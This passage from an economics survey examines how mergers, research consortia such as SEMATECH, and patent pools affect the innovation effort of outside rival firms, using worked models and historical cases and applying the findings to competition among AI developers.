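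*The impact of M&A on rivals' innovation strategy* (Valentini, 2016), which also studies this industry in Europe, suggests that rivals respond more actively. Valentini argues that merging firms are preoccupied with integration and short-term finances, which gives rivals a chance to explore new technologies. Exploration is risky, but a failure does less damage while competitors are also moving slowly. The data were consistent with rivals searching more broadly and producing more influential inventions.

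The two findings can both be true. A rival might file a quarter fewer patents, mostly by leaving the crowded field, and spread its remaining research across more technologies. Its total effort would fall, but some of its work might matter more. An AI developer that responded this way would compete less in the area everyone was watching, but could still surprise its competitors later.

### Disk drives and the last few firms

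About a dozen companies made hard disk drives in the mid-1990s, and twenty years later only three were left. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) models firms' decisions to merge, innovate, enter or leave, and fits the model to the industry's prices, sales, market shares and research spending. In the fitted model, the incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms grows from one to a few, then levels off. A merger in a crowded industry would therefore have little effect on the incentive, while a merger among the last few firms would weaken it.

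Haucap similarly considers mergers from three firms to two more likely to harm innovation than mergers from five to four, for which he sees no reliable general rule. Most of the worked examples in the previous section go from five firms to four, where a real effect might be small and hard to detect.

It is uncertain where the plateau begins. In the 2016 draft of *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake concluded that the best policy would stop mergers once five or fewer firms remained. The published version broadly supports the existing rule of thumb, which sets the limit at three. A merger between two of the leading AI developers could easily be blocked under the first limit but allowed under the second.

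*Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) tracked research spending, patents, new models and unit prices through the hard disk drive industry's final consolidation, from five firms to three in 2012. Haucap and Stiebale summarise the result as more innovation at some of the firms and mixed evidence for others. But this case can't show much about outsiders, because Toshiba was the only manufacturer outside both mergers. Toshiba also acquired production equipment that regulators had required Western Digital, one of the merging firms, to sell, and any increase in Toshiba's effort could have come from that equipment.

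Small outsiders may have a different reason to speed up, the hope of being bought. In Igami's (2019) account of merger policy, starting a company and investing in research become more attractive if the authorities allow more mergers. *The impact of pharmaceutical M&A on innovation* (Cattivelli, Cojoc and colleagues, 2024) reviews several models with the same mechanism. In one, a firm's incentive to do research rises with its chance of being acquired and falls with its size. In another, start-ups change which projects they pursue so that a buyer will pay more.

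An AI start-up might work harder after two large developers merge if it takes the merger as a sign that acquirers are paying well. But the merger also leaves one fewer potential acquirer, so the start-up might instead conclude that it is less likely to be bought.

### The break-up of IG Farben

If outsiders ease off when there are fewer competitors, breaking up a dominant firm should make them work harder. Poege (2022) tested this in *Competition and Innovation*, using the Allies' 1952 breakup of IG Farben, Germany's leading chemical company. The Allies broke it up because of its importance to the German war economy, so the decision didn't depend on the prospects for chemical research. This makes the case unusually useful, because the factors that make a market concentrated normally also affect innovation directly, which makes the effect of concentration itself hard to isolate (ProMarket).

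In the technology areas where the break-up of IG Farben reduced concentration, patenting rose strongly, mainly at German firms that had no connection with the company. Poege analysed the texts of the patents and concluded that the rise did not come from firms becoming more likely to patent their inventions.

This is the reverse of the drug companies' response, and it also fits Lee and Wilde's race. But cheaper inputs are another possible explanation. *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"* (Ederer, 2021) notes that new suppliers entered the market and prices fell. Chemical companies buy many of their materials from one another, so lower prices may have made outsiders' research easier or more profitable. If so, the break-up worked partly by undoing foreclosure. Moreover, breaking up a company that had dominated its industry for decades is not the exact reverse of a merger between two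 firms out of five.

### Why the results differ

Firms don't merge at random. Hammoudeh and Nain (2020), in *Seeking efficiency or price gouging?*, found that drug companies whose products face more competition tend to become acquirers. Matching can correct for differences that appear in the data, but not for bad news that only the companies know. Suppose the scientists at three companies lose faith in a class of drugs they are all working on. Two of the companies respond by merging to cut costs, and the third responds by cutting its research. A researcher could then attribute the third company's cuts to the merger, even though they would have happened anyway.

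Haucap and colleagues found that the decline centred on shared technology fields, but this doesn't settle whether the mergers caused it, because a scientific disappointment would also hit those fields hardest. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2016), the working-paper version, offers some reassurance because the result held up under an instrumental variable strategy, which uses only the part of merger activity that some outside factor explains. The method assumes that this factor affects research only through mergers, which the data can't fully test.

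Measures of research are also hard to interpret. *Significant Impediment to Industry Innovation* (Petit, 2017) points out that many patents never become products, that their commercial value varies widely, and that a firm can spend less on research because it has become more efficient. The paper argues against stricter merger control, and Petit wrote it with support from a research centre that receives money from companies, but the objections are sound regardless of the funding. Research spending as a share of sales, the measure that Filson and colleagues used, can also fall simply because sales have grown.

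These problems would be worse in AI. Developers keep much of their best work secret, so it would not show up in patents. Companies also record much of their data centre spending as capital investment, not research, so a developer could double its computing power without a matching rise in its research budget.

Reviewers disagree about how much the evidence shows. Haucap and Stiebale, in a paper commissioned by the European Commission, report that the vast majority of studies of completed mergers between competitors find large negative effects on innovation. Cattivelli and colleagues, who work for the economic consultancy Cornerstone Research, call the evidence on drug mergers limited and mixed, and add that researchers often can't tell one mechanism from another. The evidence on outsiders is more limited than either review suggests. The drug and IG Farben studies are the most informative,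 and both found that outsiders did less research when competition was weaker. Both concern industries in which patents protect new products for many years. High-technology firms may behave differently. When a rival buys an innovative company, they can respond by raising their own research budgets or making similar purchases.

### Google's response to Microsoft and OpenAI

We cannot estimate the average effect of major AI deals on outside firms, because there have been only a handful. An estimate would also require a group of similar developers that the deals didn't affect, but the leading developers all compete with one another, so no such group exists among them. Individual cases can still show how an outside firm's response came about.

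*Rivals' Reactions to Mergers and Acquisitions* suggests which outsiders are likely to respond. After an acquisition, rivals took more competitive actions if they depended on the same markets as the buyer, had similar resources, and had slack (spare resources). All three conditions applied to Google when Microsoft partnered with OpenAI. Google and Microsoft ran competing search engines and cloud businesses, both had large research staffs, and Google had plenty of cash.

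Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. For the next three years, Google showed little sign of hurrying and kept its conversational model, LaMDA, out of general release. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on an OpenAI model. In April, Google announced that it would merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, released its first Gemini models in December.

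The timing suggests that Google was responding to ChatGPT's success, not to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. But Microsoft supplied much of the money and computing power behind OpenAI's models, so the partnership may have affected Google through ChatGPT, more than three years after Microsoft's 2019 investment. A study that followed Google for two years after that investment would probably have found no effect.

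Google first raised its racing effort by making faster use of the people and machines it had, and increased its spending on new capacity later. It sped up product releases within months, even as it announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. According to annual reports, capital investment by its parent company, Alphabet, rose only slightly, from about $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023. It then jumped to $52.5 billion in 2024. By then, however, demand for AI services had grown so much that Google would probably have built more data centres whatever Microsoft and OpenAI had done.

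Alphabet's merger of its Brain and DeepMind laboratories was part of its response to the alliance. Alphabet already owned both, so the number of competing companies stayed the same. But the laboratories had been developing large models separately, and a joint team could put its researchers and computing power behind one main model. An alliance between two competitors can therefore push an outsider to look for its own efficiency gains, which make it a stronger rival to the allies and to other firms.

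### Acquisitions that cut off an input

Another danger is that a company will buy a firm its competitors rely on and then cut them off. European regulators ask whether the merged company would be able to do this and whether it would have an incentive to. Petit describes how the Commission applied this test to Syngenta's purchase of Monsanto's sunflower seed business. The Commission was concerned that the merged company could deny other breeders access to its germplasm, the genetic material used to develop new varieties. Smaller competitors would then have found it harder to create new sunflower hybrids for Spain and Hungary. Cutting outsiders off reduces their effort by taking away their means of competing, even if they have good reason to try harder.

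SpaceX's 2026 merger with Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, left the number of AI developers unchanged, because SpaceX wasn't one. The merger could affect outside firms mainly by giving xAI access to more money. SpaceX then bought Cursor, a coding assistant that lets programmers choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date.

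In this case, the outsider, OpenAI, was withholding the input. It would lose its sales through Cursor, but it would stop supplying a direct competitor, and some of Cursor's customers might switch to its own coding product, Codex. Anthropic had made a similar choice in June 2025, when it sharply reduced access to its Claude models for Windsurf, another coding assistant, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

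Losing a supplier can also make a company work harder. Without OpenAI's models, Cursor would depend more on SpaceX's own coding models, so SpaceX would have a stronger reason to improve them, and it has the money and computing power to try. A small sunflower breeder that loses access to germplasm may lack the means to replace it. The effect of foreclosure on effort therefore depends on whether the firm that loses the input can make it or buy it elsewhere. Cursor could still buy models from other developers, which would face one fewer competitor for Cursor's business.

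Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face raises the more usual concern that a buyer will favour itself. Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and maintains software for running them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed the $12.93 billion purchase on 3 September and promised to leave Hugging Face open, The Next Web reported.

The sunflower test gives different results for different outsiders. After the purchase, Nvidia could exclude model developers from Hugging Face's website, but it would have little incentive to, because people who download models need chips to run them. Competing chipmakers such as AMD are at greater risk. If Hugging Face's software began to work better on Nvidia's chips than on theirs, they could lose customers even if the website stayed open to everyone. They would then have to spend more on their own software to keep their position. An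 observer could check for this by comparing how soon new models run well on each company's chips before and after the purchase.

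## Research consortia and the firms left out

A research consortium, unlike a merger, leaves outside firms with as many rivals as before, and those rivals are often better equipped. The semiconductor industry has the longest record of such consortia because Japan, the United States and Europe each set them up, starting in the 1970s, in response to foreign competition.

### Agreeing on budgets and sharing results

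Firms that cooperate on research can agree on how much each will spend, or they can share their results. Economists model these arrangements separately because they can have opposite effects on spending.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled an agreement on budgets. Two firms sell the same product, and each can pay for research that lowers its unit cost. A share β of each firm's saving leaks to the other free of charge. The firms choose their research first, then compete on output. If the price is a − bQ, where Q is total output, firm i sells

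q = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ]/3b.

Here A is the unit cost before any research, xᵢ is the firm's own cost saving and xⱼ is its rival's. The result depends on the sign of the last term. When β is below one half, the term is negative, so each firm's research takes sales from the other. Firms that set their budgets to maximise joint profit take that loss into account and do less research than they would separately. When β is above one half, each firm's research helps its rival on balance. Firms deciding together do more research because they count this benefit, which a firm deciding alone ignores.

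In the table below, the price is 100 minus total output, the unit cost starts at 40, and lowering it by x costs 2x².

| Share of the saving that leaks | Each firm's research spending, deciding alone | Deciding jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 65 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 107 |

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's (1990) correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* adds that basic research probably leaks more than work on a specific product. An agreement on basic research should therefore be more likely to raise spending than an agreement on the next product.

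Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) found in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* that firms that share all their results but set their own research budgets make less technical progress, and charge higher prices, than firms that do their research separately, because each is tempted to let the others pay. Firms that share results and set budgets together do best.

The example above shows the same pattern. Unit cost falls by 8.2 if the firms work separately and a fifth of each saving leaks. It falls by 7.5 if they share everything but set budgets separately, and by 17.1 if they also set budgets together. When they share without coordinating budgets, each spends only 28, compared with 93 when they work separately. A competitor watching their budgets would think their research had collapsed, although their costs had fallen almost as far as if they had worked separately.

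These models don't have outsiders. As Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, point out, the theory generally assumes that every firm joins.

### Adding an outsider

Suppose three firms compete in a market where the price is 100 minus their total output, and each has a unit cost of 40. Each sells 15 and makes a profit of 225. Two of them then form an alliance whose research lowers their unit cost by 8, and the third firm learns nothing from that research. Each alliance member now sells 19, the price falls from 55 to 51, and the third firm sells 11 and makes a profit of 121.

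The outsider also has less reason to do research. A firm's profit in this market is the square of its sales, and lowering its unit cost by one raises its sales by three quarters. A small cut in unit cost therefore raises profit by about 1.5 times the firm's sales for each unit of the cut. For the outsider, this value falls from 22.5 to 16.5, or by about 27 per cent. If research costs 2x², as before, the outsider's best cost saving also falls by 27 per cent, and its research spending falls by 46 per cent.

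If a share b of the insiders' saving leaks to the outsider, the outsider sells 11 + 6b, so its incentive is higher than before the alliance only if b is more than two thirds. If the whole saving leaks, all three firms sell 17, and the outsider's incentive is 13 per cent higher than before the alliance.

The threshold rises with the size of the alliance. In this kind of market, if m insiders lower their costs equally, an outsider gains sales only if more than m/(m + 1) of the saving leaks to it. The threshold is one half for a single innovator, two thirds for two insiders and 93 per cent for fourteen. It does not depend on the number of outsiders, provided they all receive the same leak.

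Irwin and Klenow's *Sematech* (1996) summarises their earlier estimate that most of what a chipmaker learns from production stays inside the firm, though a significant fraction spills over. Joint research may spread more easily than this production experience, especially if the results go into machines that anyone can buy.

Among AI developers, the effect on outsiders would also depend on what the alliance produces. Outsiders can learn almost all of a training method that the members publish, but they can't use the extra computing power that the members buy together. An alliance that does both could encourage outsiders with its research while discouraging them with its data centres.

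The example assumes that the alliance achieves something its members would not have achieved alone. If it only saves them from paying for the same experiment twice, the outsider still sells 15, for the same reason that closing a duplicate headquarters did not affect outsiders in the merger example.

### Japan, the United States and Europe answer one another

Japan's VLSI project began in 1976. It was named after very-large-scale integration, which means packing many thousands of transistors onto one chip. The table compares it with the programmes that followed. Most of the figures are round, and budgets changed while the programmes ran. The ECU was the European currency unit that preceded the euro.

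| Programme | Members | Money | What it was meant to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project, Japan, 1976–80 | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba | About ¥70 billion, over 40 per cent of it public | IBM's expected next computers, and the opening of Japan's computer market |
| MCC, United States, from 1982 | About a dozen computer and chip companies at first | Tens of millions of dollars a year, mainly from members | Japan's next programme, the Fifth Generation computer project |
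| ESPRIT, European Community, from 1984 | Twelve large electronics companies helped plan it, and many smaller firms and universities took part | About 1.5 billion ECU for the first phase, half of it public | The American and Japanese lead in information technology |
| SEMATECH, United States, from 1987 | 14 American chip and computer companies | About $200 million a year, half of it federal | Japanese gains in chipmaking |
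| JESSI, Europe, from 1989 | Led by Philips, Siemens and SGS-Thomson | Nearly 4 billion ECU planned over eight years | The Japanese and American lead in chips |

SEMATECH's founders planned to match Japanese manufacturers when members could make circuit lines 0.5 microns wide, and to overtake them at 0.35 microns, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. A Pentagon task force had found Japanese companies ahead in 12 of 25 chip products and processes and American companies in only 5. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), a hostile article by a lawyer for foreign clients in trade cases, notes that the panel behind these findings included people from companies that later joined SEMATECH. Even so, the article puts the American share of the market for standard memory chips at under 10 per cent in 1986, down from a near-monopoly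 a decade earlier.

Flamm and Wang write that Japan's VLSI project partly inspired SEMATECH's cooperative structure, because people in both Japan and the United States believed the project had greatly advanced Japanese technology. Yet SEMATECH began seven years after the project ended. American companies reacted most strongly once they had lost customers to Japanese chipmakers, much as Google sped up after ChatGPT succeeded, not after Microsoft first invested in OpenAI.

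The three-firm example doesn't predict this kind of response. Before the alliance, lowering its own cost by 8 would have raised the outsider's profit by 216. After the insiders have lowered theirs, matching them would add only 168, because the outsider shares the market with two lower-cost rivals. If the research cost 190, the outsider would have done it before the alliance but not afterwards, unless somebody else paid at least 22 of that. Governments did pay in several of these programmes, for reasons other than the firms' profits. The Pentagon wanted a domestic supply of advanced chips for its weapons. An alliance can give foreign firms less commercial reason to do research and still provoke their governments into funding a rival alliance.

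It is harder to show that the foreign firms themselves responded to SEMATECH. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, shows that Japanese chipmakers had outspent American merchant producers (which sell chips to other companies) on new plant and equipment by at least 15 per cent every year since 1982. The gap jumped to about 60 per cent in 1988, and SEMATECH had opened only a few months before that year began. But a shortage of memory chips in 1988 also gave Japanese companies very large profits to invest, so the jump is weak evidence of a response to SEMATECH.

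New consortia continued to form in response to earlier ones in the 1990s. According to Flamm and Wang, SEMATECH became a model for a new set of Japanese consortia in the middle of the decade. SEMATECH initially admitted only American-owned companies and turned away a Japanese applicant in 1988 (accounts differ on whether it was Hitachi's American subsidiary or NEC). In 1995, it decided to work with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers, and by 1999 it had become International SEMATECH, with 5 foreign companies among its 13 corporate members.

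Bringing the outside firms into a single consortium ends the competition between alliances, but customers don't necessarily benefit. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, found that two competing ventures can lead to lower prices than a single industry-wide venture.

### Did SEMATECH's members spend less, or did outsiders spend more?

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested whether SEMATECH raised its members' research spending, by committing them to work each would otherwise have left to the others, or lowered it, by letting them share work each would otherwise have done separately. The data covered 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including 6 of the 14 founding members. The comparison controlled for each firm's usual level of research, its age, its research in the previous year and conditions common to all firms in a given year.

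After SEMATECH began, members' research spending as a share of sales fell by 1 to 1.8 percentage points relative to other firms. Irwin and Klenow calculated that SEMATECH had reduced members' research spending by about $300 million a year, based on a drop of 1.4 points and members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion. They concluded that members had mostly saved money by sharing research.

The word "relative" is important here, as the simple averages show.

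| Research spending as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% | +0.9 |
| Other firms | 7.4% | 11.3% | +3.9 |

Average spending rose in both groups, but by less among members, and statistical adjustments reduced this difference without reversing it. A relative fall of 1.4 points could mean that members spent 1.4 points less because of SEMATECH and outsiders didn't react. It could equally mean that members spent what they would have anyway and outsiders spent 1.4 points more to keep up. The estimate would be the same in both cases, because the method treats any effect of SEMATECH on outsiders as part of the conditions common to all firms that year. Irwin and Klenow acknowledge this limit. Their $300 million figure assumes that the consortium had no effect on other firms, so it can't be used to measure that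 effect.

All fourteen current and former members were also asked directly, and five replied. Three reported no effect on their total research budget and two reported a reduction. This is slight evidence that members cut their budgets, because nine companies didn't answer.

Factors unrelated to SEMATECH might also have raised outsiders' spending. Reason describes how new design software let small teams produce specialised chips in months, and how companies such as Altera and Xilinx prospered by designing chips and paying others to make them. Both companies are among Irwin and Klenow's non-members. A young design company has few sales and large research costs whatever its rivals are doing. The comparison corrects for permanent differences between firms and roughly for age, but not for a change in technology that helped design companies more than big manufacturers.

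Flamm and Wang found further problems when they reworked Irwin and Klenow's study. Twelve of its 71 companies weren't directly involved in making or designing chips, and ten designed chips but didn't manufacture them. Irwin and Klenow had also swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets, and one of the estimated cuts turned out to be close to zero. Flamm and Wang corrected the errors, added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. They still concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but their estimates were imprecise and changed with the choice of companies and years.

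In 1998, research spending jumped as a share of sales across the chip industry, but by some of Flamm and Wang's estimates, SEMATECH membership lowered a company's share by more than five percentage points that year. They speculate that the consortium's earlier work had put members far enough ahead to spend less while other chipmakers spent heavily to catch up. If so, effort was a strategic complement for those outsiders, unlike in the three-firm example. But chip sales were weak in 1998, which would have raised research spending as a share of sales anyway.

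Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan of how SEMATECH's technical announcements affected share prices. The announcements raised the share prices of members that made both chips and computers, such as IBM, but did little for members that mainly made chips. There was some evidence that non-members gained too. In the three-firm example, an outsider gains only if more than two thirds of the saving leaks, so gains for non-members would suggest that much of the saving leaked. Investors may also have expected weaker competition, which would help outsiders even if nothing leaked.

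It is also an open question whether joint research replaces members' own research or adds to it. Irwin and Klenow's reasoning assumes replacement, but Flamm and Wang describe a case in which joint research adds to members' own work. Suppose two companies must each spend 30 on preliminary work and then 20 on a product that will bring in 45. Alone, each would lose 5, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 35 and gains 10, so sharing raises their combined spending from nothing to 70. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* also models firms that do joint and independent research at once, and finds that each kind encourages the other. A firm outside such an alliance would face new products that would not otherwise exist.

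In research that Flamm and Wang list among the few empirical studies of the subject, Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara examined many government-sponsored consortia in Japan. They found that participating companies often spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because knowledge spread between members. Consortia did better when members had more to learn from one another and when the work was close to basic research. They did somewhat worse when members competed directly for customers.

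This result resembles d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's prediction that cooperation raises research when spillovers are high. But most of the evidence again compares participants with other firms. If the consortia led outsiders to do less research, as in the three-firm example, the difference between the two groups would have grown even if participants had changed nothing. In Japan, a cut by outsiders could therefore be mistaken for an increase by participants. At SEMATECH, an increase by outsiders could be mistaken for a cut by members.

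### Who could buy the machines

Firms outside SEMATECH complained most about access to equipment. In 1989, engineers from Cypress Semiconductor visited Westech, which made machines for polishing silicon wafers, and weren't allowed to see one of them. Cypress's president, T.J. Rodgers, learned why a year later, when he read a contract between Westech and SEMATECH as an expert witness in a tax case. By Rodgers's account, reported in Reason, the contract barred Westech from selling the machine to non-members for a year after its normal launch.

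SEMATECH confirmed that such agreements had existed and argued that members, who were paying $100 million for new technology, should have the first chance to use it. The argument has some force, because if outsiders can buy the same machine on the same day, each firm has a reason to leave the consortium and let the others pay. But the delay was still a temporary foreclosure. Equipment makers also lost a year of sales to non-members, and Irwin and Klenow report that they joined those firms in opposing the delay.

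SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. It also dropped its plan to license its knowledge only to members for two years, then to other American firms for a nominal fee. According to Reason, suppliers could from then on sell to anyone at any time. Irwin and Klenow add that members kept a right of first acceptance, which could still put them six to nine months ahead of outsiders.

In terms of the three-firm example, the change raised b, but the remaining delay kept it below one. A delay harms an outsider more when the technology stays useful for less time. SEMATECH planned to move from one generation of chips to the next over several years, so nine months was only part of a generation. If an alliance of AI developers had sole use of a new chip for nine months, its members might finish a whole generation of models before outsiders could start.

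Joining SEMATECH was no solution for many small companies. Members paid 1 per cent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5 per cent, and one with sales of $3 billion only half of 1 per cent. Members also had to send engineers to Texas, often for two years. GAO auditors interviewed executives of ten chipmakers outside the consortium for *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). Most said the main reason they hadn't joined was that their companies were too small to afford the dues. Their companies had generally received slight benefits at most from its research, although five of the ten thought it was helping the American industry at least moderately.

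These interviews are limited evidence because GAO published them less than a year after SEMATECH lifted the equipment ban, and better machines take time to improve a factory. They also covered benefits to the executives' companies, not changes in research budgets. Even so, the slight benefits the executives reported are far from a leak of two thirds.

Opening the results to outsiders can also give an alliance's members less reason to stay. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had moved away from manufacturing methods towards grants for equipment makers. They didn't cite the end of the ban, but the two changes together had made membership less valuable, because more of the money was going into machines that non-members could also buy.

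### Research ventures and collusion

Companies that meet regularly to plan research also have opportunities to discuss prices and output. Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* quotes an earlier economist's warning that firms that work closely on research may coordinate in the rest of their business too. Since 1984, American law has applied looser antitrust rules to joint research on the assumption that the members will still compete to sell their products.

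In the earlier example of three firms, with the insiders' costs 8 lower and no leak, the outsider would respond differently if the insiders also colluded by setting their output together, as a merged firm would.

| | Before the alliance | Joint research only | Joint research and collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 55 | 51 | 57.3 |
| Insiders' share of sales | 67% | 78% | 59% |
| Outsider's sales | 15 | 11 | 17.3 |
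| Outsider's gain per unit from a small cost saving | 22.5 | 16.5 | 23.1 |

The insiders sell less and the outsider expands, as after a merger in the Cournot model. The outsider then has slightly more reason to do research than before the alliance, even though its rivals' costs are lower. An outsider that expands after its competitors start a joint laboratory may therefore be responding to high prices rather than to the research.

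Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts used American data to test whether research ventures help their members collude, by looking at changes in the members' market share. That share should rise if a venture only makes its members more efficient, but it can fall if the venture helps them restrict output. The data showed signs of collusion where many ventures linked direct competitors. Ventures between companies that didn't compete with one another appeared to make them more efficient.

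Sovinsky studied which firms join research ventures. In 1993, the American authorities gave cartel members a stronger incentive to confess, which made collusion riskier without changing the scientific value of a research venture. Firms then became less likely to join these ventures, as one would expect if some had been joining partly to collude.

In the example, the two insiders would earn less by colluding, a combined 642 instead of 722, as in the merger paradox. Collusion is more reliably profitable when it includes nearly every firm, which may be why the signs of it appeared in large networks of overlapping ventures. A small alliance stands to lose more if an outsider expands, so it has more reason to invite the outsider to join.

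## Patent pools and the firms left out

A research consortium can keep its results secret for a while, but a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even if they develop it independently. When several owners combine their patents in a pool, an outsider usually negotiates one licence instead of many, at a price the members set. If the members refuse an outsider a licence or charge it more than they pay themselves, it faces stronger rivals that may also sue it together.

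### Patents that need each other and patents that compete

Two patents are complements if a manufacturer needs both to make a product, and substitutes if either is enough. Suppose two owners each hold one patent on a machine. The number of machines sold is 100 minus the price, making a machine costs nothing, and manufacturers compete so hard that the price equals the total royalty.

| Patents | Total royalty | Machines sold |
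|---|---|---|
| Complements, licensed separately | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Complements, pooled | 50 | 50 |
| Substitutes, licensed separately | 0 | 100 |
| Substitutes, pooled | 50 | 50 |

Owners of complementary patents charge too much when they act separately, because each ignores how its royalty reduces the other's sales. A pool accounts for those lost sales, so the royalty falls and the market grows by half. Owners of substitute patents undercut each other until the royalty falls to zero, and a pool ends that competition. Manufacturers outside the pool therefore have a larger market to do research for when the patents are complements and a smaller one when they are substitutes.

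American courts have been slow to settle on this distinction. Gallini (2013) describes how they allowed almost any patent agreement in 1902 but by 1948 condemned even a pool of complements. Researchers can therefore compare pools formed under very different rules.

### The sewing machine pool

The first American pool, the Sewing Machine Combination, lasted from 1856 to 1877. It ended lawsuits between the inventor Elias Howe and the manufacturers Singer, Wheeler & Wilson, and Grover & Baker. Their patents covered the lockstitch, which interlocks two threads. Outside firms paid the pool $15 per machine at first and $7 from 1860, and the members set aside part of the income for lawsuits.

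The pool lowered the total fee for the nine patents that a state-of-the-art machine required, as the theory of complements predicts. But *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2013) points out that the pool also left outsiders with higher fees and a greater risk of litigation than members, so members could make machines more cheaply.

An outsider can lose from such a pool even though its fee falls. Suppose three firms make machines at a cost of 40 per machine, the price is 100 minus total sales, and two of the firms each own an essential patent and charge 10 per machine for it. Each owner pays 10 to the other, while the outsider pays 20, sells 5 machines and earns 25. The owners then form a pool, stop charging each other and cut the outsider's fee to 15. The outsider's sales fall to 3.75 machines and its earnings to about 14, because each rival's cost fell by 10 per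 machine and its own fell by only 5. To gain sales, the outsider would have to save more than two thirds as much per machine as each rival does, the same threshold as for research that leaks from an alliance of two.

Suppose the outsider could make a different machine that would earn it 20 whatever the pool's members did. It would earn more from the lockstitch before the pool formed, but would switch to the other machine afterwards.

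*Patent pools and innovation in substitute technologies* (Lampe and Moser, 2013) used new data on patents and on firms entering the industry to compare the sewing machine pool's technology, the lockstitch, with its substitutes. It found that innovation increased substantially in the chain stitch, a technically inferior substitute that loops the thread through itself and can unravel if the thread breaks. New firms also moved towards substitutes. This is surprising, because a pool that makes the main technology cheaper should make substitutes less attractive. It probably happened because this pool made the lockstitch cheaper mainly for its members.

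The effort that went into the chain stitch did not make up for a slowdown in the lockstitch. In an earlier article, published in 2010, Lampe and Moser found that patenting fell after the pool formed, especially among its members. Because that fall could have meant only that firms had become less willing to patent, they also collected figures on how many stitches a minute the machines could sew. By that measure too, progress was slower while the pool lasted.

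Comparing the two stitches helps control for the Civil War and changes in the demand for clothing, which affected both. But the comparison can exaggerate the loss of effort. If inventors moved ten patents' worth of work from the lockstitch to the chain stitch, the gap would widen by twenty patents while the total stayed the same. With only one industry and one pool, it is also hard to rule out that the lockstitch was running out of easy improvements.

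### Twenty industries in the 1930s

Lampe and Moser looked beyond a single case and studied pools that formed in twenty American industries between 1931 and 1938, covering products from hydraulic pumps to furniture slip covers. Hoping to end the Depression, the government exempted most industries from antitrust law from 1933 to 1935, and it did not return to strict enforcement until 1938. Pools from these years therefore show what firms agree to when regulators allow it.

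The Patent Office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses. Lampe and Moser compared 433 subclasses that contained a pooled patent with 828 related ones that didn't, using 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948. They found the related subclasses in the patents, where examiners list other fields that an invention touches. For the Phillips screw, the pool's field was threaded fasteners, and the comparison fields included machinery for making them.

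After a pool formed, a field produced 0.36 fewer patent applications a year for each patent it had in the pool, a fall of about 14 per cent from the average of 2.47. The fall averaged 9 per cent over the first five years and 17 per cent after that. Applications had not declined before the pools formed, which makes it less likely that firms pooled their patents because a technology was already exhausted.

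This study does measure outsiders, since non-members filed about 97 per cent of the applications. When Lampe and Moser dropped the members' patents, the fall was still 14 per cent. Non-members' output also fell by 12 per cent when patents that later inventors cited were given more weight, so the decline wasn't limited to trivial patents. But these outsiders were everyone else who applied for a patent in the field, so some may have been lone inventors or companies that never competed with the pool.

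Did the outsiders do less research, or did they do it elsewhere? The simple averages leave room for both.

| Average applications per field per year | Before the pool | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fields with pooled patents | 2.54 | 2.40 |
| Related fields | 2.70 | 2.94 |

Multiplying these averages by the number of fields gives roughly 3,340 applications a year before the pools and 3,470 after, a rise of 4 per cent. The rise may only reflect general growth in patenting, but it means the fall in the pools' fields doesn't show that research fell overall.

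Lampe and Moser also compared the pools' fields with more than 69,000 others, few of which could have gained much research from any one pool. The estimated fall in this comparison was 12 per cent, so research moving into neighbouring fields can explain only a small part of the original 14 per cent. Outsiders did leave the pools' fields, but it is unknown where they went, because inventors who scattered across hundreds of other fields would hardly show up in either comparison.

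Lampe and Moser attribute the departures to weaker competition. Licence fees and legal risks changed in all the pools' fields, but almost all of the decline came from fields that contained pooled patents from competing firms. An earlier draft, *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, traces the decline to fields where a pool combined substitutes. The evidence for the competition explanation is narrower than the headline figure suggests, since only 38 of the 433 fields contained pooled patents from more than one firm.

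Company records suggest that pools reduced competition in two ways. An outsider accused of infringement had to face all the members in court, and some members agreed to divide the market among themselves, which made it hard for anyone else to enter. The glassware pool, an extreme case, grew to more than 600 patents on machines that made 94 per cent of American glass containers. It also set production quotas and kept licensees from adopting competing technology, so they could neither expand nor redirect their effort within the industry.

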